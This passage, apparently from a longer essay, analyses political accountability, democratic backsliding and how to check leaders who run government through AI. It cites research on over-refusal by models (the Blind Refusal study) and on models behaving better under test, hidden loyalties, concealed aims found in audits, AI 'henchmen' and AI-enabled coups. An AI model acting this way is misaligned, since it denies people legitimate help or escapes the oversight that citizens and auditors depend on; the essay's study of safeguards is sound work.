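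Strictly, *p* is the risk of dismissal that the abuse adds. A leader who already has an 80 per cent chance of losing the next election can add at most 20 percentage points to it, so his expected loss from dismissal rises by at most 20. Leaders who expect defeat are therefore particularly dangerous. Voters can also demand such perfect conduct that office is worth only 30 to a leader, in which case even certain dismissal would not deter him from taking 40 on his way out. In Ferejohn's model, voters therefore have to let politicians benefit enough from office to want to keep it.

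Brazilian mayors may serve only two terms in a row, so voters can't threaten a second-term mayor with defeat at the next election. The economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) tested whether this affects corruption, using audits of towns that the federal government had picked by lottery. Mayors who could still run again misappropriated 27 per cent less money than those who couldn't. Term limits stop leaders from ruling for life, but they also give them less reason to avoid corruption in their last term.

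The threat of prison can help fill this gap. If a removed leader also faced a punishment as bad for him as losing another 50, he would lose 150 instead of 100, and a 27 per cent chance of removal would deter him from taking 40. But a leader who has already committed the crime has 150 to lose by leaving office, so he will fight harder to stay.

Some leaders would not respond to any of this. A fanatic who values crushing a minority at 200 would do it even if he were certain to lose an office worth 100. To stop him, somebody else must be able to block the order.

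### Madison's precautions

James Madison, who helped draft the American constitution, made the case for checks and balances in *Federalist* 51 (1788). He thought elections were the main control on a government, but that experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions" as well. He wanted to give each branch of government both the means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. This can work even if legislators are no better people than the president, as long as they would lose something if he took their powers.

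In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) argue that dividing power restrains leaders, and so helps voters, only when the executive and the legislature have conflicting interests and both must agree on policy.

Suppose a president and a legislature can each draw money from the same treasury without asking the other. If the president leaves money there, the legislators may take it, so he gives up money and the voters may be no better off. Two bodies like this could easily steal more than one would. Now suppose the president decides how much tax to raise, the legislature decides how to spend it, and neither can act alone. If he raises an extra 10 for himself, the legislators will spend it on their own projects, so he has no reason to raise it.

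The arrangement fails if the two can make a deal. A president whose party controls the legislature can offer to raise the extra 10 and split it. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that such cooperation is common in the United States, where Congress resists mainly presidents of the other party. It also matters whether each body has the power to refuse. South Korean law gave Yoon's cabinet a part in declaring martial law, but the ministers could not stop him, whereas the Assembly, which his opponents controlled, could.

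Persson and colleagues add that separated powers can help voters get information. A president and a legislature that both want credit for a popular policy, or want to avoid blame for a failed one, have reason to reveal what the other did. Voters are then more likely to discover abuse, which makes it less attractive to both.

A body that restrains the president can also abuse its own power. Peru has had seven presidents since 2021, and voters directly elected only one of them. Some scholars blame the country's democratic decline on an authoritarian legislature.

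### Why voters remove checks

Voters sometimes choose to weaken the checks on their presidents, even though those checks are supposed to protect them. In December 1999, 72 per cent of those who voted in Venezuela approved a constitution that replaced the two-chamber legislature with a single chamber and moved some of the legislature's powers to President Hugo Chávez. In 2008, 64 per cent of Ecuadorian voters approved a constitution that let President Rafael Correa suspend the legislature. In January 2009, 61 per cent of Bolivian voters approved one that strengthened Evo Morales's presidency.

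*Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) presents a model in which poor voters are the majority and elect a president who partly shares their interests but also wants money for himself. A rich minority can't win elections, but it can sometimes organise well enough to bribe him.

Suppose taxes raise 100. A president without checks keeps 20 and gives 80 to the poor. He already has the mix of money and popular policies that he likes best, so the rich wouldn't gain from any bribe large enough to sway him. With checks, he can't take anything for himself, and the poor get the whole 100 if nobody bribes him. But because he gets no money from office, a smaller bribe can sway him. If he cares enough about money, the rich can pay him less than 20 and receive the revenue that would have gone to the poor.

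The choice then depends on how likely the rich are to organise. If that probability is *q*, the poor expect 100 × (1 − *q*) with checks and 80 without them, so they should vote to remove the checks when *q* is above 20 per cent. More generally, they should do so when *q* exceeds the president's take as a share of the revenue available for redistribution. The rich therefore gain from every increase in *q* up to 20 per cent, but beyond that point voters give the president full power and the rich lose their influence over him.

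So a remedy for either dictatorial or plutocratic rule can lead to the other. Very rich AI companies would make the problem worse by making it more likely that somebody can buy the president. A would-be dictator could then truthfully say that billionaires control the legislature, and ask voters to let him govern without it.

Voters do not always have to choose between the two. If honest judges would prevent a proportion *s* of the bribery, the relevant probability falls from *q* to (1 − *s*) × *q*. If *q* is 40 per cent and judges stop 60 per cent of the bribery, the probability falls to 16 per cent, and the poor do better by keeping the checks. A country whose rich buy politicians has a good reason to strengthen its courts before it weakens its legislature, although stronger courts help less if the rich can bribe judges too.

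The evidence for the model is suggestive. Acemoglu and colleagues used data from a 2008 survey of people in 18 Latin American countries on whether they would support a president who closed the legislature. In countries with weaker democracies, poorer people and those who favoured redistribution were more likely to say yes than their counterparts in stronger democracies. Supporters of the changes in Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia often complained that an oligarchy controlled politics. But presidents did not say in their speeches that checks had made them cheap to bribe, and many voters may just have liked the president and wanted him to get his way.

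The model also covers only one term, so the president has no later election to cancel and the poor never need to take his powers back. This leaves out the main danger, that a president without checks might keep 20 in his first term and 60 in his fifth. Venezuela is now among the least democratic countries in the world.

### Removing checks a little at a time

Elected leaders now weaken democracy in steps more often than they abolish it overnight, which is rare. Each step looks too minor or too technical to justify a crisis.

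The accountability condition shows why this can be worthwhile. Suppose a leader whose office is worth 100 to him could gain 40 from a large abuse, but would face a 60 per cent chance of removal, so he waits. He first puts an ally in charge of the public broadcaster, then changes how the country appoints judges, then redraws the electoral districts. Each step carries a 2 per cent risk of removal, an expected loss of about 2, and makes removal for a large abuse 10 percentage points less likely. After three steps, his expected losses total about 6, and the chance of removal for the abuse is 30 per cent. The abuse now brings him an expected gain of 40 − 30, or 10, so he is about 4 ahead overall, and the next abuse will not require the same preparation.

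Voters could stop this by punishing the small steps, but many don't. In an experiment published in 2020 by the political scientists Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik, Americans chose between invented candidates, some of whom held undemocratic positions, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party. Only a small fraction of voters put democratic principles ahead of party or policy.

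*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures how common this has become. It comes from V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg in which more than 4,200 scholars and other experts rate countries. The report counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Forty-four countries were becoming more autocratic, and 28 of these had been democracies when their decline began. Democracy had since broken down in 15 of the 28. V-Dem had identified eight of the other 13 as declining only in the last two years, so they may decline further.

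The list leaves out countries whose decline has ended, either because democracy recovered, as in Mauritius, or because a stable autocracy replaced it, as in Turkey. These figures therefore don't mean that a democracy in decline has a 54 per cent chance of breaking down.

Hungary has had the largest decline of any country on the list that did not first go through a period of democratisation. It was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán took office in 2010. His government gradually removed checks on its own power, restricted the press and undermined the quality of elections. Since 2018, V-Dem has classed the country as an autocracy that holds elections, though its figures end before the April 2026 election. El Salvador declined faster. The constitution banned immediate re-election, but a legislature controlled by Nayib Bukele's party replaced the Supreme Court's judges, and he won a second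 term in 2024. The legislature abolished presidential term limits the next year.

Governments censored the media more in 32 of the 44 countries and repressed civil society more in 30. About half weakened elections or other checks on the executive. We would expect this pattern from leaders who want to make their removal less likely, since voters can't punish abuses they never hear about. Controlling the news is also easier to get away with than cancelling an election.

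V-Dem's ratings depend on experts' judgement, and some researchers think experts have become too gloomy. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and in 2024 reported little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. Such measures can miss a leader who wins real votes after silencing the press. The disagreement is a reason to trust well-documented cases more than global totals.

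How much democracy appears to have declined in the United States can depend on the measure used. Nord and colleagues lowered the country's democracy score by 24 per cent in a single year and judged that legislative constraints on the president had weakened by a third in 2025. Its scores for elections stayed the same, partly because V-Dem reassesses those only in election years.

### Democracies that recovered

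V-Dem lists ten countries that have turned back towards democracy after a decline. Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland reversed the decline before democracy broke down. Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia restored democracy after a breakdown. Benin has made only small improvements, and Thailand remained an autocracy throughout.

Most of these countries changed direction when the people in power lost an election. Brazilian voters replaced Jair Bolsonaro in 2022, and Polish voters gave a majority to a coalition of opposition parties in 2023. In Guatemala, the opposition candidate Bernardo Arévalo took office despite many attempts to overturn his victory. A party that had governed Botswana for almost six decades lost in 2024 and gave up power peacefully. So even a badly weakened democracy may recover if officials still count the votes honestly and the loser has to leave office.

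Repairing the other institutions takes longer. Poland's score is still below its 2015 level, and its government has had difficulty undoing some of what its predecessor did. If a new government leaves its predecessor's judges in place, they may block its reforms, but removing them quickly weakens the rule that governments don't choose their own judges, and the next government may then remove judges too.

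Researchers disagree about how long democratic recoveries last. *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (Marina Nord and four co-authors, 2025) found that 73 per cent of declines in democracy in the previous 30 years had turned around, and that 90 per cent of all turnarounds since 1900 had restored or improved on the earlier level of democracy. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr, 2025) replied that many countries soon slide back. Both can be right, because a country may regain its old level and then lose it again. Zambia restored democracy in 2022, but by 2025 V-Dem again classed it as an autocracy, though a borderline one.

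All of these recoveries took place in states still run by people. They are good evidence that voters can remove a leader who has weakened the courts and the press, but little evidence that voters could remove one who has also used AI to replace the officials and police who would have to accept his defeat.

### A good ruler without checks

Checks also stop good leaders from doing useful things, so some people would prefer a wise ruler with unchecked power. They often mention Lee Kuan Yew, who was prime minister of Singapore while it went from poverty to wealth. A newer version of this hope is that a well-meaning person will control a very powerful AI system and use it for everyone's benefit.

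*Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, tested how much individual rulers affect economic growth. It examined 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, and compared growth in the years before and after. Leaders often lose office because the economy is doing badly, which can make such comparisons misleading, but deaths of this kind have little to do with the economy. Growth changed after the deaths by more than chance would explain. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year.

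The effect of a leader's death on growth came from autocracies, particularly those where the leader faced few constraints. There was no detectable effect in democracies, but the sample of democracies was small, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Growth improved after some autocrats died and worsened after others, which shows that people under an unconstrained ruler depend heavily on who that ruler is. The study does not show that autocrats are worse for growth on average.

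A ruler can also determine whether his country becomes a democracy. In a 2009 paper, Jones and Olken compared assassinations that killed a leader with attempts that failed, since luck often decided whether the leader survived. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed.

Suppose people could be certain their first ruler was good. He is worth 10 a year to them, while a democracy, with its delays and compromises, would be worth 6. When he dies after 20 years, the country is 80 ahead of where democracy would have left it. His successors inherit his unlimited power. If a quarter of them are tyrants worth −20 a year, and they rule for as long as the good ones, the average is 2.5 a year. A democracy would then gain 3.5 a year on the dictatorship and catch up about 23 years after the first ruler's death. In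 the long run, dictatorship is better only if fewer than about 13 per cent of successors are tyrants, and tyrants may well last longer than good rulers because they are more willing to kill their rivals.

The first ruler may not stay good either. If he has a 2 per cent chance each year of becoming cruel, paranoid or senile, the chance that this happens within 20 years is about one in three. By the time he gives his subjects a reason to dismiss him, they no longer have the power to do so that they had when they appointed him.

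A good ruler might restore the checks before he died, but nobody could make him do it, and his courtiers would lose by it. He could also hand power to an AI system that kept his values after his death. This would solve the problem of succession but preserve his mistakes. A kind and well-educated European king in 1750 would probably have thought it natural that women had no part in government, and a system that kept his values would still exclude them.

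People who cite Singapore chose it after it had succeeded, so its example does not settle the matter. The economists William Easterly and Steven Pennings found that growth during a leader's time in office is a poor guide to how much he contributed, since luck and conditions abroad also affect it. People choosing a ruler would have even less evidence, because they would have to judge him before he had ruled.

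### Whether checks can keep up with AI

Even sound checks could fail if AI lets a leader seize power before anyone reacts. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, shares Fisher's worry about slow institutions. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that a leader with a vast AI workforce might get around existing checks. Chin and colleagues also list late information and badly timed intervention among the ways a group can lose control.

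Suppose a government unlawfully orders a benefits agency to cut a million people's payments, and a court takes 13 weeks to rule against it. If 1,000 caseworkers each process ten cases a working day, they will have cut 650,000 people's payments by then, and the ruling can still prevent the other 350,000 cuts. AI agents might process the whole list over a weekend, so the ruling would come too late to prevent any of them.

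The speed of AI makes much less difference when a check comes before the action. If the law forbids cutting the payments until the court has approved the order, 13 weeks of deliberation delay the government but don't harm the claimants. A court's slowness, which weakens its review of what a leader has already done, can help restrain him when he needs its permission. Governments could therefore respond to faster AI by requiring some checks before an action instead of after it, provided that the systems carrying out the orders wait for approval.

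Requiring a leader to get permission makes most sense for actions that are hard to reverse or that would weaken the checks themselves, such as changing the electoral roll or replacing the instructions of every police system at once. Requiring it for everything would make government so slow that voters might support a leader who promised to abolish the checks. For emergencies, a law can let the leader act immediately but end his emergency powers after, say, 72 hours unless the legislature renews them. The powers then lapse even if the legislators are slow or he prevents them from meeting.

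Human institutions can also act quickly when the question is simple. South Korea's National Assembly voted to end martial law within hours of its declaration, months before the Constitutional Court ruled on President Yoon's removal.

The institutions that check leaders could use AI too. Hadshar, like Fisher, wants several branches of government to have access to the best systems. This would address the imbalance between a president with millions of AI workers and a legislature with a few thousand human staff. A committee could then search every contract a ministry had signed that week instead of sampling a few. But if the legislature relies on the same supplier as the president, one company's error or secret instruction could mislead both. And a legislator who approves a 2,000-page request because an AI summary recommends it is not exercising much judgement.

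Leaders are hardest to restrain in war, because a government under attack by fast AI weapons may have only minutes to respond and could lose if it had to wait for a vote. But a leader who wanted to overthrow the other branches would also need control of the armed forces. Legislators could approve certain defensive responses in advance and require a vote for anything else, especially the use of force at home. A leader could still exploit this by calling a domestic protest a foreign attack, as long as the armed forces accepted that description.

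## Checks on institutions that AI runs

When AI agents run an office, the people who control the software decide whether it waits for a court's approval, even if the law requires it to wait. Checks on an AI-run institution therefore have to restrain everyone who can alter the software, including technicians and suppliers unknown to the public.

### Six powers over an AI system

Controlling an AI system involves at least six powers, and different people can hold them. The table shows one way to divide these powers in an office that pays benefits.

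| Power | What a misaligned holder could do | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing the system | Tell it to refuse a whole district | The director proposes changes and outside approvers must agree |
| Training it | Remove its refusals or add a hidden loyalty | The supplier, under outside audit |
| Updating it | Swap the audited version for another | A separate technical agency that may install only audited versions |
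| Granting access | Shut out inspectors, or let the system read medical records | An official whom the director cannot dismiss |
| Reading its logs | Find out who complained | Auditors, courts and legislators, and each claimant for her own case |
| Shutting it down | Stop all payments during a political dispute | Any of several bodies for a few days, and a court for longer |

Training needs the most protection, because whoever controls it can undo the other safeguards. Davidson and colleagues want different teams of people to control different stages of a model's development, even once AI could do all the work. They also want security that holds against an AI company's most senior executives, who are best placed to demand an exception.

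Most of these powers are safer when several people must agree to use them. The power to shut the system down is an exception. A system that is doing harm should stop quickly, so it helps if any one of several bodies can stop it, though this also makes false alarms more likely. If each of three bodies independently has a 10 per cent chance of stopping the system without good reason in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent, and people waiting for rent money would suffer each time. A pause could instead freeze new instructions and new refusals while the office goes on paying its existing claimants.

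Dividing the powers this way assumes that the people behind an AI system are what matters. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" alongside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among all four. It argues that AI already screens job applicants and decides on loans with little human involvement, while the law treats it as a product, a platform or infrastructure and often recognises its power only after developers have made the important design choices. The paper doesn't claim that AI is conscious or should have a person's rights.

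That is a fair criticism of late regulation, but a fourth actor can check the state only if the state doesn't control it. An AI system that a president can instruct and retrain adds to his power, regardless of its legal status. Describing it as an actor might even help him blame it for his own decisions.

### Several approvals

The simplest way to restrain someone who can instruct an AI system is to require other people's consent. Suppose each approver has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, and a corrupt approver lets any order through. If three approvers must all agree, a bad order passes only 1 time in 1,000 (0.1³).

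Honest approvers make mistakes, so the next table also assumes that each approver has a 10 per cent chance of blocking a good change.

| Rule | Chance that a bad order passes | Chance that a good change passes |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 90% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 72.9% |

Requiring approval from two out of three approvers is better than relying on a single approver on both counts. Requiring all three to agree blocks more than a quarter of good changes, so it makes sense mainly for orders that could do great harm.

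These figures depend on the approvers being independent. The housing office described earlier required a second administrator's approval, but both administrators worked for the director. If one leader appoints all three approvers from his own circle, either all of them are corrupt or none are, and a bad order passes 1 time in 10, as it would with a single approver. Three copies of one AI model would also fail together. If there is even a 5 per cent chance that the leader has captured the appointments, a bad order passes about 5.1 per cent of the time under the unanimity rule, and a fourth approver lowers this only to about 5.0 per cent. Letting the opposition, a court and the public auditor choose one approver each would help much more.

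O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that the US Congress list the government uses of AI most open to abuse, such as criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and military operations at home, and forbid these uses by default. To use a particular system, the president would have to send Congress a description of it, its safeguards, its authorised users and the changes he wanted to be free to make. Congress could amend these terms and then pass a law permitting that one system. Officials who deliberately used an unapproved system would face penalties, as would suppliers who knowingly helped them. The ban would not apply to testing or to some narrow, less dangerous tools.

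O'Keefe compares this to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. If one AI system does most of a department's work, the system's design matters at least as much as who is in charge.

He concedes that Congress is gridlocked and unpopular, but thinks that automating the executive branch without congressional oversight would be worse. To prepare Congress for that oversight, he would give it its own AI office, with separate staff for the majority and the minority. The minority's experts could then publish what the majority preferred to overlook, although a majority loyal to the president could still approve whatever the president sent to Congress.

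An approved system would also be hard to recall. Congress would need to pass a new law to withdraw its permission, and if the president vetoed that law, opponents would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. An expiry date, which O'Keefe suggests for the riskiest systems, avoids this problem because the president has to ask Congress again.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Approvers can examine an AI system before anyone uses it, but not every order that people give it afterwards. The AI itself could refuse some of those orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in government should be "loyal to their principals, but only within the bounds of the law". It calls an agent without that limit an AI henchman. A henchman obeys the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble. A human official also has to worry about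 going to prison herself.

O'Keefe and colleagues use the example of a prison to show how AI henchmen could leave victims without a remedy. A prisoner needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. After he is disrespectful to a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's sight. Under American law he can sue the warden, and the state will probably cover the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and forges the note, the prisoner can't sue the agent, because it isn't a legal person. He can't sue the medical staff either, because they believed the note, and the state may be immune.

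O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents and bar agents from certain government jobs unless their developers can show that they are rigorously law-abiding. Older proposals had programmers translate a few rules into code, but today's models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, and a future agent could consult a lawyer in hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues do not rule out a ban on AI agents in government, but they are sceptical of one because agents could improve public services, rival states may adopt them anyway, and governments may need trusted AI to supervise AI they don't trust.

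*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines both the legal basis for giving AI agents duties without full legal personhood and whether developers could build agents that fulfil those duties. The technical question looks harder, because training makes forbidden behaviour rarer without ruling it out, and AI systems have sometimes behaved better in tests than in ordinary use.

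Even an AI agent that always obeyed the law could not prevent every abuse, because it might not know the facts. In a story in *Liberty by Design*, a president tells the FBI's AI to make a case against his political opponents, and it answers that this would be illegal. He then says he has reason to believe that one of them is a terrorist working with an enemy state. The AI agrees to investigate, and a foreign government's AI supplies forged evidence.

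Abuse can also be legal. O'Keefe imagines a system that combines records from many agencies and finds thousands of real crimes. A government could use it to pursue its opponents and ignore its friends, and each defendant would find selective prosecution very hard to prove. A ruler who controls the legislature can also change the law. Russia's parliament passed the penalties in the draft register, so a law-following agent would have enforced them. Fisher wants government AI to follow the constitution as the courts interpret it, which helps as long as the courts are independent.

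### Company rules about seizing power

Some AI companies have written rules that cover lawful abuses too. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its Claude models should behave. In it, the company asks Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the person is acting openly. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges some specialised models don't fully fit it. The Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent, rules out using OpenAI's models for persecution, mass surveillance or targeted exclusion. The housing director's order would probably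 break both companies' rules.

Models may not follow such rules. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power from some people to others. In one request, the chair of a national records commission says that a citizens' assembly has the final say on disputed public facts, and asks for the best strategy to get that authority for himself. Eighteen of the 24 models refused. A single request can't show how often models refuse in general, and most people who wanted such power would hide their aim better. But the result shows why a country can't rely on refusals alone, since the chair needs only one model that will help him.

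Models can also refuse people who have good reason to break a rule. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 configurations of language models for help in evading rules that did not deserve obedience, for instance because they were absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the time, even when the request raised no separate safety concern. Another AI model classified the answers, so the exact figure depends partly on its judgement. Someone trying to get round a dictator's travel ban might therefore receive less help than the official who enforces it. Models would distinguish between these two people better by checking whether a request would weaken elections, courts or the press than by checking whether it breaks a rule.

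A company that decides what its models will refuse gains some power over the governments that use them. According to Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*, the US Defense Department retaliated against Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, partly by trying to label it a supply-chain risk. In March 2026 a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction. Voters chose neither the company's managers nor its limits, so even people who like the limits have a serious reason to object to the company having this power.

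However, refusing gives a supplier less power than commanding would. A supplier that won't help with surveillance can't order a ministry to do anything, and the ministry may be able to buy from someone else. The objection is much stronger if one supplier runs most of a government. Legislators could then write the main refusals into law themselves and forbid suppliers to add secret ones.

A leader might also order a supplier to remove the refusals, as the general does in Fisher's other story. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but reply that those with wide support and little effect on productivity are harder to remove, and that some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw an easy opportunity. They also suggest that developers avoid making versions without refusals, or at least require several people's permission to use one and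 record everything it does.

### Audits for hidden loyalties

An AI system might refuse every improper request from a minister and still secretly serve an executive at the company that built it. Davidson and colleagues want outside auditors to look for such hidden loyalties in the model's internal workings, its training data, its training code and the history of changes to that code. Questioning the model isn't enough, because someone may have trained it to give reassuring answers.

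A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues suggests that auditors are much more likely to find a model's hidden aim when they can examine more than its answers. The researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams could study the model's internals and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only question the model and did not find it. The three successes are encouraging, but a company with far better AI than its auditors might hide a model's loyalty more thoroughly than the researchers hid this aim.

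An audit covers only one version of a model, and a controller could replace that version the next day. Davidson and colleagues recommend taking a digital fingerprint of the model to prevent this. A mathematical function turns the billions of numbers that make up the model into a short code, and changing any of those numbers almost certainly changes the code. If several bodies store the code and keep checking it against the model in use, they will notice any swap. The office's standing instructions need a fingerprint too, since a new instruction can change what the model does without changing its numbers.

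Fisher expects AI to do most audits, because people could not keep up with the work. He thinks this could also ease companies' fear that auditors will leak their secrets, because an AI auditor that found nothing wrong could erase everything it had seen.

To address the problem of who audits the auditor, Fisher proposes starting now, while people still build AI systems and can report wrongdoing. Auditors would establish that the first advanced systems were trustworthy, and each generation of systems would then check the next. Because one untrustworthy generation would compromise all the later ones, he wants several companies' systems to check one another.

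AI auditors might also share the faults of the systems they audit. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Rival companies train their models on much of the same text, so an auditor from one company might misread a pension rule in the same way as the system it audits from another. But the two models are unlikely to have been made loyal to the same executive unless somebody has tampered with both. Checking one company's AI with another's is therefore better at exposing sabotage than at catching ordinary mistakes.

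Testers can measure an auditor by planting faults for it to find. An auditor that finds 18 of 20 planted faults is probably good at finding faults of that kind, but the test doesn't measure how well it finds kinds that the testers didn't think of. Davidson and colleagues warn against relying on a leading company's own AI to audit its models, because that AI might itself be secretly loyal.

### AI for legislatures and courts

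Legislators also need to know what a system does once it is in use. Congress created inspectors general in 1978 to report illegal activity inside government agencies, but the executive hires and manages them. Fisher wants Congress to have its own AI inspectors, at least as capable as the executive's AI and with as much total computing power. These inspectors would read every instruction to the executive's AI agents, every output and the reasoning in between. If they found unconstitutional behaviour, Congress could quickly suspend payments for the executive's computing.

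Congress may not need equal computing power to discover large-scale abuse. Suppose an agency makes 500 unlawful refusals and Congress's AI checks a random 1 per cent of all decisions. The chance that the sample misses all 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. Even if the AI recognises only one in five of the unlawful refusals it checks, it has a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. But if the agency issues one secret order to arrest a judge, the same sample has only a 1 per cent chance of including it. Greater computing power is more useful for finding such rare acts and for exposing careful forgeries.

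Access to everything would also give legislators many military and personal secrets. In Fisher's story, a sealed AI reads the records and shows a small committee of senators only those that look suspicious. The senators then depend on whoever sets up the AI, because they never see the records it doesn't flag. They could reduce this dependence by examining a random sample of those records themselves.

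Suspending payments stops an AI only if someone else owns the computers and will switch them off. In Fisher's darker story, the AI runs in government-approved data centres, which its developer can't access. If a government owned its machines, they would keep running even if Congress stopped paying for new ones. For a real veto, a legislature would need more direct control, such as monthly approval codes that the software needs to run and only the legislature can issue. The president's technicians might still rewrite the software to work without the codes, so another body would have to control updates.

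The main benefit of AI for courts would be finding patterns across cases. Tribunal members in Australia ruled against Robodebt one case at a time. A court with an AI system that could compare thousands of files might have quickly seen that they all contained the same unlawful calculation. It would still have needed somebody to bring the case and a government willing to obey the ruling. In Fisher's story, automated hearings begin within minutes, but a human judge reviews the important ones and decides whether a full trial is necessary.

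### Several suppliers and open models

If an office buys AI from two suppliers, it can use each system to check the other. Suppose the housing office receives 10,000 claims a month, and the two systems normally disagree about 300 of them. If somebody tampers with the first system so that it refuses 800 valid claims from one district, the number of disagreements rises to about 1,100, and nearly all the extra ones come from that district. The auditor can then see where to look, even if the second supplier doesn't know what went wrong.

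Comparing AI systems from two suppliers costs an office more than using one system, and the comparison fails if an administrator can instruct both systems to do the same thing. The suppliers may also rent the same underlying model from a third company, in which case the office is in effect using only one system.

Davidson and colleagues think that having several AI suppliers matters most in the military. They would also bar any one person from directing enough AI systems to carry out a coup. This limit would have to be low, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

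Open models let outsiders check the government without its permission. Fisher wants some models to be fully public, including their training data and methods, so that anyone can search them for hidden behaviour. He would also guarantee every citizen an allowance of computing power that nobody could sell or take away. In his story, a million people pool their allowances to examine a new AI that the president wants Congress to approve. They discover that it will accept unconstitutional orders when it believes nobody is testing it.

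The same openness helps people who want an obedient system, since anyone who can retrain a model can try to remove its refusals. Fisher thinks open models should be weaker than the best closed ones, strong enough to help citizens follow what their government does but too weak to design weapons. Open models are therefore more useful for helping people check a government than for ensuring that the government's own AI behaves as it should. A citizen's computing allowance would have a weakness similar to that of a digital identity, because a government that ran the data centres could cut off its critics.

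### Appeals that do not depend on the software

Estonia's separate databases and access logs can reveal that an official has misused somebody's records, but a person who has lost her housing support also needs someone with the authority to restore it. If she can appeal only through the website used to refuse her support, the people who control it can also block her appeal. She may be unable to log in at all if an office has locked her digital identity.

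European Union law provides part of this protection. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions with serious effects that rely solely on automated processing, though national law can allow them with suitable safeguards. The EU's AI Act classes systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk. Before a public authority uses one, it must assess the system's effects on people's rights. It must also assign trained people with the power to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. The authority must tell people that it is using the system, and they can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in the decision. For some forms of remote face recognition, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for the police and border authorities.

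The AI Act's duties for these systems do not yet apply, because the EU postponed them to December 2027. Neither law requires an authority to keep a way to apply or appeal that doesn't depend on software. National regulators do much of the enforcement, so a government that has captured its regulators faces less risk of enforcement, at least until somebody takes the case to a European court.

People who oversee AI may approve whatever it suggests. In a 2022 article, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are largely unable to do what such policies expect of them. Workload is one reason. A reviewer who has to sign 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. In addition, she may have to justify her decision only when she disagrees with the software.

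Courts can treat a decision as automated even when a person formally makes it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of Schufa, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. It held that producing the score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender makes the final choice. By the same reasoning, a benefits decision would still count as automated if a clerk always accepted the computer's recommendation.

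Better procedures can make human review more useful. An office can have reviewers decide some cases before they see the AI's suggestion, and add a few cases with known errors to see how many they catch. It can also judge reviewers on whether their decisions are upheld on appeal, rather than on how many they make. Clerks also need regular practice, because if they decide cases only when the software breaks down, after a few years nobody in the office will know how to do it.

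### The housing office with new checks

Suppose the housing office, which gets 10,000 claims a month, normally refuses 20 per cent of them. AI agents decide 9,500 of the claims. A computer outside the office picks the other 500 at random, and caseworkers decide them from the original documents without seeing what the software would have done. If a quarter of the roughly 2,000 refused claimants appeal, the caseworkers also hear roughly 500 appeals, in person if the claimant prefers. If each caseworker handles 50 cases a month, the office needs 20 caseworkers, a tenth of the 200 clerks it once employed.

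The director still wants to refuse all 1,000 claims a month from the district that voted against the government. The agents decline when he orders this plainly, so he tells them instead to demand extra proof of income from people on certain streets, knowing that hardly anybody there can provide it. He needs the approval of two out of three people, chosen by the opposition, a court and the public auditor, to make this a standing instruction. He persuades two of them that the streets have a problem with fraud.

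The agents then refuse all 950 claims they handle from the district, while the caseworkers refuse about 10 of their 50. The auditor sees the difference within a month and freezes the instruction. The office then goes back to paying claims under the old rule. The refused families can also appeal to a caseworker who has the power to pay them.

A more patient director would be harder to catch. If he raised the district's refusal rate from 20 to 30 per cent, 95 more households a month would lose their support. The 50 claims that caseworkers decide in a month are too few to reveal this, because chance alone often moves their refusal rate by about 6 percentage points. After six months they would have decided 300 claims, and a gap of 10 points would be about four times the usual variation. By then the agents would have wrongly refused about 570 households, and only those that appealed would have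 got their money back.

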